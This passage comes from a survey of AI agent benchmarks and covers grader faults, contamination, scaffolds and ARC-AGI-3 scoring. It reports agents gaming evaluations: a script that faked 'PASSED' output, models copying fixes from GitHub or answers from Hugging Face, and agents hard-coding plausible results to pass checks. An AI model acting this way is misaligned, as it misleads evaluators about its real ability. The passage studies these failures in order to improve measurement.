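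The two language models checked only failed runs, so they could find good work that the grader had marked wrong, but not bad work that it had marked right. Removing the 24 faulty tasks would leave 26 and raise the standard error of an 80% success rate from about 5.7 percentage points to 7.8. Repairing tasks keeps the sample larger. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training that uses τ²-bench, reports that the current release contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Scores from before and after those fixes are not directly comparable.

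Most of SWE-bench's faults arise because developers wrote its tests to check one patch, after discussions that the agent never sees. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, the issue asks for a diagram-drawing tool to be able to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers happened to create and the issue never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another task, the developers' patch fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the instruction describes only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

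Tests can also be too lenient. One SWE-Bench Pro task required a new cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests covered only the cache's error handling. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. Their review of all 731 public tasks gives the fullest count of such defects for this family. The table lists each task once, under the defect that its main change addressed.

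| Main defect | Usual effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | Task becomes too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or the agent's environment | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
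| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Not all of the 480 tasks, which make up 66% of the set, gave wrong results. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for instance to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Some of the faults these changes fixed affected a score only when a run crashed or ran out of memory. OpenAI separately audited SWE-Bench Pro for tasks with serious faults and estimated that about 30% were broken.

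Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as a defect. In OpenAI's audit, software engineers found 249 broken tasks, while the automated pipeline found 200. In the audit by Dan and colleagues, engineers rejected the automated claims about 45 of 200 flagged tasks, most often claims that an instruction gave away the solution. To validate their repairs, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve each revised task without seeing the original task or the developers' patch, and kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking whether the new wording looks clear.

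A grading program returns the same verdict every time, but as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues, this consistency is not evidence that the verdict is right. SWE-Bench Pro's original grader also ran in the workspace the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could score 1 without editing any of the project's code, by replacing the workspace's Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Their version applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading it.

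Faults of this sort do not necessarily change a ranking much. Terminal-Bench, a test of agents on command-line tasks, had issues in about a third of its tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) repaired them and found that the old and new rankings were still highly correlated, although individual scores had moved noticeably. A flawed test may therefore still be useful for choosing between two agents, but it is less reliable for estimating how often an agent will fail.

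### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model has encountered its tasks or answers beforehand. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its issues and patches come from public projects that AI developers also use as training data. To check for signs of memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition in the original patch, including a check for a missing password that the fragment did not mention.

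GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases. There was also evidence that memory affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Contamination makes the problem of over-strict tests worse, because a model that remembers the original patch can meet requirements that are missing from the instruction.

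Other evidence of contamination is weaker than it looks. Liang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models identified the file to edit much more accurately on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from elsewhere. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that reviewers selected the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which might make the right file easier to find. It distinguishes whether answers were available for training from whether an agent could reach them during the test. It found wide exposure to contamination across nine test configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but fewer confirmed incidents.

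One confirmed incident involved the scaffold rather than the model's training. In December 2025, the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page announced the removal of all results from one scaffold because the worked examples it showed the model included tasks from the test. The refund and payment errors described above came from runs with this scaffold. They are still real examples of what agents did, but the scaffold's success rates were not a fair measure of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

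Agents can also find answers while they work. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved. Only 237 of those results held up once the researchers blocked GitHub. Their revised test blocks all network access except the connection to the model, and removes later versions of the code from the project's history. These measures prevent retrieval but cannot remove what a model learned in training, which may include the public fixes because they are older than the tested models.

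### Whether SWE-bench scores are still informative

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, that is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If none of the 82 were solvable, a perfect agent would score about 84%, only about three points above the best score. A much higher score could come from memorized solutions as easily as from skill.

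The audit probably missed many tasks with the opposite fault, tests that accept incomplete work, because o3 would tend to pass such tasks and OpenAI examined only those it often failed. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents the research group's own runs, now labels the test "Flawed".

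OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew its endorsement in July, based on its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. Because 80.3% and 30% add up to more than 100%, at least a tenth of all the tasks must have been broken ones that the best model passed, either despite their faults or because of them.

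The repaired version from October 2026 has 642 tasks, and the best agents solve nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 in the same scaffold solved 99.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex solved 96.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5, in a simpler scaffold, had the lowest score of the 11 systems at 87.2%. One reason to be cautious about the exact order is that the researchers looked for defects partly by studying failed runs of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to find faults that had hurt those two models than faults that affected only others.

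Scores range more widely on a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%. The subset contains tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, so its scores are low by design and do not estimate success on ordinary repairs. Each task is worth about two percentage points. The subset helps distinguish strong systems from weaker ones that score similarly on the full set. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30.

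Scaffolds mattered less here than they had for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each. Two models' scores varied by less than two points, while the third model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. A scaffold can't add much to a score that is already near the top of the scale, but it can still change how many tokens a model uses. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

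Dan and colleagues argue that a nearly solved test is still useful. It can distinguish between the cheaper models that many companies run, and comparisons of cost or speed make more sense when every task is solvable. A company can also rerun the test whenever it updates its agent and investigate any failure on a task that all recent systems solve. However, the full set can no longer show which leading model is best at repairing software. A score near 100% also does not mean that software engineering as a whole is solved, because every task in the test has a specification clear enough for an engineer to follow without asking questions.

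### Better tests and their trade-offs

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) is the most recent general guidance, and draws on earlier audits and on experience of building tests. It lists flaws including incomplete graders, evaluation software that agents can exploit, contamination and missing statistical tests. It recommends that tasks have real business value, be written or specified by experts in the field, and be difficult for the best current agents. It also recommends that results show where an agent fails as well as its average score.

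Steunebrink also recommends testing the grader with control submissions, whose quality the test-maker already knows. The simplest control is an agent that does nothing, and running one in 2024 would have revealed the problem with τ-bench's refusals. When Dan and colleagues ran two controls on their repaired test, the developers' own patch passed every task and an empty patch failed every one. If a task must be graded with a rubric instead of a program, Steunebrink recommends comparing the grader with human judges before anyone relies on the scores.

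*ExpertCrowd-SWE* is one of the two tests that Steunebrink uses as illustrations. Its experts write new tasks for codebases unfamiliar to the agent instead of collecting old issues, so there is no published patch for a model to memorize. They also write each task's grader from the specification, with several weighted criteria. This avoids the accidental requirements of inherited tests, but someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. A patch that fixes the main fault but misses an edge case might receive most of the credit under one expert's weights and much less under another's.

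Expert authors matter for realism as well as accuracy. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 4.7% of the failures it recorded came from broken tasks, such as those that sent agents to defunct search engines. Replaying a sample of tasks before release would catch many of these. It would not catch a solvable task that no practitioner would recognise as part of their work, so the study recommends that domain experts define both the tasks and what counts as professionally acceptable work.

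The advice to keep tasks difficult suits developers comparing the strongest models better than it suits employers. An airline whose callers mostly want simple cancellations needs to know how often an agent gets those right, but a test that drops every task the best agents can solve would leave them out.

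## How general-capability tests work and what their scores show

Anyone designing a general-capability test has to invent tasks that require the ability they want to measure, because they have no company policy or project test suite to take rules from. Current tasks range from single tool calls to games whose rules the agent has to discover.

### Tool calls in isolation

In one BFCL task, a user wants Spotify to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15. The model receives this request with a description of a function, `spotify.play(artist, duration)`, and should respond with two calls, one per artist. The grader checks the calls without running them. It parses each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values, and compares the tree with a reference. For this reason, *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for agents,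 rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four tests it used.

BFCL's basic categories differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it has to make. The "simple" category has one function and one call, so the only difficulty is filling in the arguments. The "multiple" category offers several functions, of which one is right. The Spotify request is "parallel" because it requires several calls, and "parallel-multiple" tasks require both choosing among functions and making several calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes a correct solution as a set of calls and a set of dependencies, in which one call needs the output of another. None of the four categories has any such dependencies. Ana's rebooking would not fit into any of them, since the agent cannot write the booking call until its search has returned a flight.

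BFCL's later, multi-turn tasks come closer. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes each such task in the fourth version as containing a conversation, a set of working tools and the expected sequence of calls. In one task, the model operates a stock-trading service. Other tasks withhold a function the model needs, or offer nothing suitable, so the right response is to make no call. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports the criticism that matching syntax may still miss much of what happens when software calls real functions.

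Using tools well takes more than making valid calls, so a buyer would also want to see how the agent handles tools that time out, return stale records or produce results that require it to change its plan.

### Questions that need many skills

One GAIA question comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. The agent has to say how far the butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. It must read the nutrition label in the photograph, calculate fat as a percentage of weight, find the 2020 version of a Wikipedia page, subtract the standard from that percentage, and round the result to one decimal place to get the accepted answer, "+4.6".

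Grégoire Mialon and colleagues introduced GAIA in 2023 and reported that people answered 92% of its questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. By late 2025, the best agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard scored about 75% on the public questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best score is probably higher now.

A high score does not prove that the agent combined all those skills, because GAIA grades only the final answer. An agent that found the answer posted online gets the same score as one that did the arithmetic. GAIA also requires agents only to provide information, not to change anything, so the score is weaker evidence of how they would perform in work where a wrong action does damage.

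Meta's *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in a simulated set of consumer apps that keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. A scenario might have the agent ask the user's colleagues who is ordering a taxi, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Time passes while the agent reasons. The agent fails if it orders straight away or is still deliberating ten minutes later. Other scenarios contain ambiguous requests or add noise to the environment. The grader checks the agent's "write actions", which are actions that change something, such as sending a message, so a researcher can see which action went wrong.

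Gaia2 has 800 original scenarios. According to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, Meta made another 320 by altering a subset of them. In some scenarios, an autonomous agent replaces an app such as Shopping or Email, and the tested agent has to negotiate with that agent to get what it needs.

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall result in the Gaia2 paper, completing 42% of scenarios at the first attempt, but it failed on the time-sensitive ones. Kimi K2, the best open model, completed 21%. These models date from 2025 and their scores are out of date, but the results are still useful because they show that the model with the highest average was a poor choice for work with deadlines. A claim about a real assistant would need more than a Gaia2 score. It would also need evidence from real apps and from colleagues who reply late or answer a different question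 from the one the agent asked.

AgentBench, an early suite from 2023, pools environments instead. *TinyLLM* (2025) describes its purpose as evaluating reasoning and decision-making in interactive settings.

### A whole computer or a set of apps

In one OSWorld task, the user wants the agent to enter a folder of recent receipts in a bookkeeping spreadsheet. The agent receives screenshots of an Ubuntu desktop and uses the mouse and keyboard. It has to open each receipt, read the date and amount, find the next empty row, type the entries and save the file. When it stops, a script written for this task checks the contents of the saved spreadsheet.

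An agent that can operate a desktop might do much of the office work that people do on computers, without special connections to each program. But OSWorld's tasks mostly use free software on a fresh machine, so a company that keeps its accounts in an old Windows program, with ten years of irregular entries, would need to test the agent on that program.

Agents now score well above OSWorld's human baseline, which gentic.news' tracker page *Claude Opus 4.8* gives as 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, shows the leading agent at 90.2% in August and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run. The human figure comes from the original 2024 test, in which computer-science students attempted tasks they had not seen before. In July 2025 the OSWorld team fixed more than 300 faults to produce the "Verified" version. The students may have lost points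 to those faults, so the agents' true lead is probably smaller than 18 points. The students also were not experienced with every program in the test, the way a bookkeeper is with spreadsheets.

OSWorld 2.0, the successor, leaves agents more room to improve, though how much depends on the scoring rule. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when a task has to be completely right. Simular's agent Sai scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without it. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, so the two systems are not directly comparable, but both score much lower without partial credit. An agent that enters nine out of ten receipts has done most of the bookkeeping task but left the books wrong. Partial credit helps a developer track progress, while an employer who plans to leave the agent alone needs the strict score.

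AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps and the digital lives of about 100 fictional people. The agent writes code that calls the apps' 457 functions instead of using the apps on a screen. To split a household bill, for example, an agent might look up the flatmates in one app, find the amount in another and send payment requests from a third. The grader accepts any sequence of steps that leaves the apps in the correct final state, but it also checks for changes that the task did not call for, such as a payment request to the wrong person. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can coordinate several services through code, though AppWorld's functions come with clean documentation that many companies' internal systems lack.

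### Skill and the acquisition of skill

All of these tests measure how well an agent does things that its developers could have prepared it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that this kind of skill is the wrong thing to measure when testing intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. Suppose two programs play a game equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after ten. They would get the same score, but only the second has given much reason to expect that it would learn a different game quickly. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from that experience.

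For one stable job, an agent's skill may be all that matters. An airline has no reason to care how many practice bookings its agent needed if the agent now books correctly. How efficiently the agent learns starts to matter when the fare rules change or a customer brings a problem it wasn't trained for.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside, and no two puzzles share a rule. Chollet designed them this way so that neither knowing many facts nor practising a lot would help.

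ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that language models' scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and that a preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Models took less time to do well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from March 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on it.

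*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's description of the third test, gives one reason to doubt that such scores reflect only fluent reasoning about new puzzles. Developers can have a model generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. The Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, translated the number 3 into green and 6 into magenta. This is ARC's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. The model's training data evidently included ARC material, so the format was not new to it, though this does not prove that the data included the hidden puzzles.

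### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, sends a single action, such as a key press or a click on a cell, and receives the next grid. It isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, labelled tu93, the player moves through something like a maze. GPT-6 Astra first worked out how to navigate, then how to deal with guards, then how patrols move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a special setup that allowed it to write code, the model built a small program for each of these and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

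The scoring is an attempt to turn Chollet's efficiency into a number. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline, a is the number the agent took, and the ratio h / a cannot count for more than 1.15. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

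These choices have odd effects at the low end. An agent that finishes all five levels in twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the human number on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores 40%. momom2 complains in *momom2's Shortform* that the formula penalises below-human performance for no good reason and is informative mainly near the human level. The Foundation argues that a plain ratio would give half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person, which blurs the difference between good and mediocre play. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a very low score should be read as showing that an agent is far from human efficiency, not that it learned nothing.

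A typical person does not score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the line "Humans score 100%". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation could keep a game if at least two of them finished every level. This shows only that some people can solve each game at first sight. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, and momom2's rough estimate is 40–80%.

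### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. Scores had hardly changed by May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. They then rose quickly, and in September ARC Prize began to publish two scores for some models. One comes from its standard setup, which is the same for every provider, and the other from a "Provider Adapter", which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize calls both setups harnesses, although they function as scaffolds.

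The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the December results.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
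| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79–81% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz gave Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, slightly below Faisal's figure of 81.2%. The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which lists one score per model without naming the setup. For the newest models, that score matches the adapter result, and for models tested before September, it must be the standard one. Plotting the page's scores as a single curve therefore mixes the two setups, and shows OpenAI's models jumping from 7.8% in July to almost 100% in September. On the standard setup alone, they still improved very quickly, from 7.8% to 62.7% over the same period and then to 70.3% in November.

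### What the gap between setups says about "general"

The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains from earlier in the game. OpenAI examined the standard setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. That setup deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest messages were dropped too. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of dropping it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

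Memory made more difference to GPT-6 Astra's score than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, in ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that a truly general system should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its rerun, ARC Prize also argued that a shared setup allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI argues that the standard setup removes something its models learned to rely on in training and have in every product, so it tests them under conditions no customer will meet.

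How to interpret a score achieved with extra software depends largely on whether that software contains knowledge of the games. Early in 2026, a team at Duke University built a scaffold with access to a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. Such a scaffold gives the agent a person's insight into particular games, and it doesn't help where that insight doesn't apply. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about ARC. It keeps the model's own thoughts, as the same features do when the model writes software. The 100% is therefore a legitimate result for GPT-6.2 Astra as people actually use it.

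The 70.3% result shows that the ability to learn a new environment depends on both the model and its memory. A company can lose much of that ability by putting the model into a custom scaffold that discards its reasoning. The result also complicates ranking models by generality. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but trails it slightly with the adapter, so which one counts as "more general" depends on what each is allowed to remember.

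An agent designed specifically for the games can score well with a much weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that runs an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. It tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. The competition uses different hidden games from the commercial tests, so the score does not show that Frieder's agent is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but the agent's design reflects a person's understanding of how to play games of this type, so the score would be weak evidence that the agent could, say, learn an unfamiliar accounting system.

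### How much of Chollet's idea the score captures

By the test's measure, GPT-6 Astra learns more efficiently than people. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, the model usually uses about as many actions as a person.

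An action count covers only part of what Chollet had in mind. It leaves out the reasoning between moves, which can be very long. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game for 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The count also leaves out what the model learned in training, and on Chollet's definition a system that starts with more knowledge should get less credit for the same result. The Foundation tries to control for this by making its hidden games unlike existing video games and the public examples, which limits the advantage but doesn't measure it.

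The number of moves also doesn't show how a player worked out the rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) pairs recordings of people thinking aloud as they play with records of language-model agents playing the same games, and marks where each noticed a rule, made a mistake or corrected a mistake. Such data could show whether agents and people learn in similar ways, which would make it easier to guess where the agents will fail.

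The games also have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result impressive and says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks. A direct test would be to put the same agent, with the same memory, in a series of real workplaces it has never seen, where the goal is vague and some rules are unwritten.

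### What a saturated general test can still show

ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter is now saturated, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. OSWorld-Verified is nearly saturated.

Like the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-3 can still separate weaker models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%. Some of that gap may come from the setup, which ARC Prize's page does not name, but a company could not have predicted the gap from the models' scores on static puzzles alone.

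A saturated test can also help engineers find faults in a scaffold. They could run GPT-6.2 Astra on the 25 public games inside their company's own scaffold and, if it scores poorly, first check what information the scaffold discards between steps. A good score would be much weaker evidence, because the games have been public since March and may have been in the model's training data.

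## Running the same agent across different domains

A developer might advertise a model with scores of 85% on airline service, 88% on desktop work and 95% on software repair. These scores often come from three different agents that share a model, because each test requires a particular interface and whoever runs the test usually gives the model a scaffold to match. A company that wants one agent for all three jobs cannot tell from these scores how well that agent would do.

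### Incompatible interfaces

ICLR Blogposts illustrates the problem by describing the code that three tests use to connect an agent. τ-bench passes the agent a message from the customer or a tool, and the agent must return a message. WebArena, whose tasks take place on websites, passes the agent the history of the run, and the agent must return one browser action, such as a click or a scroll. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a computer on which to run commands. An agent made only for WebArena therefore cannot ask a τ-bench customer for a reservation number.

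A researcher can write an adapter, but has to settle questions that the test leaves open. SWE-bench has no standard instructions on how to solve an issue or submit the solution, so each team writes its own. τ-bench has instructions, but they are part of its reference agent. They combine the agent's job, helping the customer and following the policy, with rules that suit one design, such as never sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Those rules make little sense for an agent that acts by writing programs.

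A poor adapter can greatly lower an agent's score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison of coding scaffolds in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

Researchers have responded in three ways. They can keep the evaluation harness the same across tests, or the protocol, or the agent itself.

### One evaluation harness, many scaffolds

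The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* uses the same evaluation harness for every test. A researcher wraps a scaffold in a single Python function that takes a task and returns a response, and the harness starts the virtual machines, logs every model call and tracks the cost. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, with nine models on nine tests covering web navigation, software, scientific research and customer service.

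The scaffold usually changed with the test. For software repair, the team used SWE-Agent, which has its own commands for editing code. For CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of published papers, it used CORE-Agent, whose prompts steer the model towards that job.

On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots. Running the test cost $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, although the two combinations differed in accuracy by only two percentage points.

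The study is also known for finding that higher reasoning effort can reduce accuracy. According to its abstract, this happened in most runs, but the count behind that claim, 21 of 36 comparisons, includes cases where accuracy stayed the same. It is safer to conclude that extra reasoning often did not improve accuracy for these four models from 2025.

The team used a language-model tool to search the logs of three tests for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of the results by hand. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the team found eight cases of an agent finding the official answer, either in the test's dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two science tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the checks. Eight cases could hardly have changed the rankings, but agents can look up answers far more often than that. In early runs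 by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

The logs also showed conflicts between scaffolds and tests. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models put their explanation in the answer field, which lowered their scores. Across the three tests, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, but a low score in a domain may partly reflect how well the agent was connected to the test.

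### One protocol, many agents

BrowserGym standardises how agents connect to web tasks (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*). The agent has a browser and a chat window. At each step it can receive the conversation, a list of open tabs, the page's structure, a screenshot and any error from its last action. It can respond with a browser action or a chat message, so an agent built for BrowserGym could click through an airline's website and ask Ana a question. But in 2024, none of the web tests in the literature involved a conversation with the user.

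*WorkArena* (2024) introduced BrowserGym along with a test of office work. According to the paper, adding a task to BrowserGym requires only three functions, which set up the task, clean up afterwards and check whether the agent succeeded. An optional fourth function solves the task. An agent's designer still decides which observations to use, how much history to keep, and whether the agent acts by naming page elements, giving coordinates or writing Python.

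Those decisions can greatly affect a model's score. In a preliminary experiment for *WebChoreArena* (2025), a test of tedious web chores, GPT-5 completed 50.0% of 102 tasks with the standard BrowserGym agent and 19.6% with another agent, listed as "BrowserGym Code". A shared protocol makes agents easier to compare, but a model's score still depends on the agent it runs in.

Harbor does for command-line agents what BrowserGym does for web agents, and now covers many more domains. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each Harbor task as an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. Each test suite needs one adapter, and each agent needs one integration. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 test suites, which required a little over 100 adapters and integrations in total. Connecting every agent to every suite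 separately would have required at least 1,760 integrations.

Contributors check that an adapter has not changed a test by running the same agent and model on the original and adapted versions and comparing the scores. This check misses some faults. While looking for hard tasks, reviewers examined four from Gaia2, which tests agents in a simulated world of consumer apps. Harbor's version never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. Anyone who saw only the resulting scores of zero would have concluded that the agents were bad at this kind of work.

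Shi and colleagues used Harbor to run eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 test suites, at a cost of more than $300,000. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with any company's models, and in its own developer's scaffold: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's. After adjusting for the difficulty of each suite, they estimated a spread of 0.451 between the best and worst models and 0.087 between scaffolds, on a scale of 0 to 1. The model appears to matter about five times as much as the scaffold. But the models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the differences among leading models would be smaller.

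Shi and colleagues also selected 82 of the hardest tasks, from 29 suites, to make Harbor-Index, which is cheap enough to run on a single agent. The best result was 28.0%, from GPT-5.5 in Codex. The score is low by design because a task qualified only if three leading models had failed at least two-thirds of their attempts. About a third of the hardest candidates were left out because they were broken.

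### One agent in every environment

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, kept the agent's code, prompts and starting tools the same in every environment. Each environment supplies a written description of the task and how to act in it, sometimes with extra files. The agent sends actions in one standard format and receives files that may contain text or images. It can write programs or notes for a particular environment during a run, but the developer does not add any.

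The agent consists of Codex, a workspace for files, and a small program that tells Codex to continue if it stops early. Rodionov tested it on three very different kinds of task: the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, 106 labyrinths from the AGI Maze collection, and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Two versions of the agent differed in a single instruction. In the baseline version, Codex was told to keep working until it had finished. In the "stop-and-report" version, it was told to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. Codex received only an automated reply to these reports, with a reminder of its goal, a suggestion to reread the description if necessary and an instruction to carry on.

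The table gives average scores, with the baseline first and stop-and-report second. AGI Maze, like ARC-AGI-3, rewards efficiency as well as success. The last column shows an agent that Rodionov had designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench | ARC-AGI-3, specialised agent |
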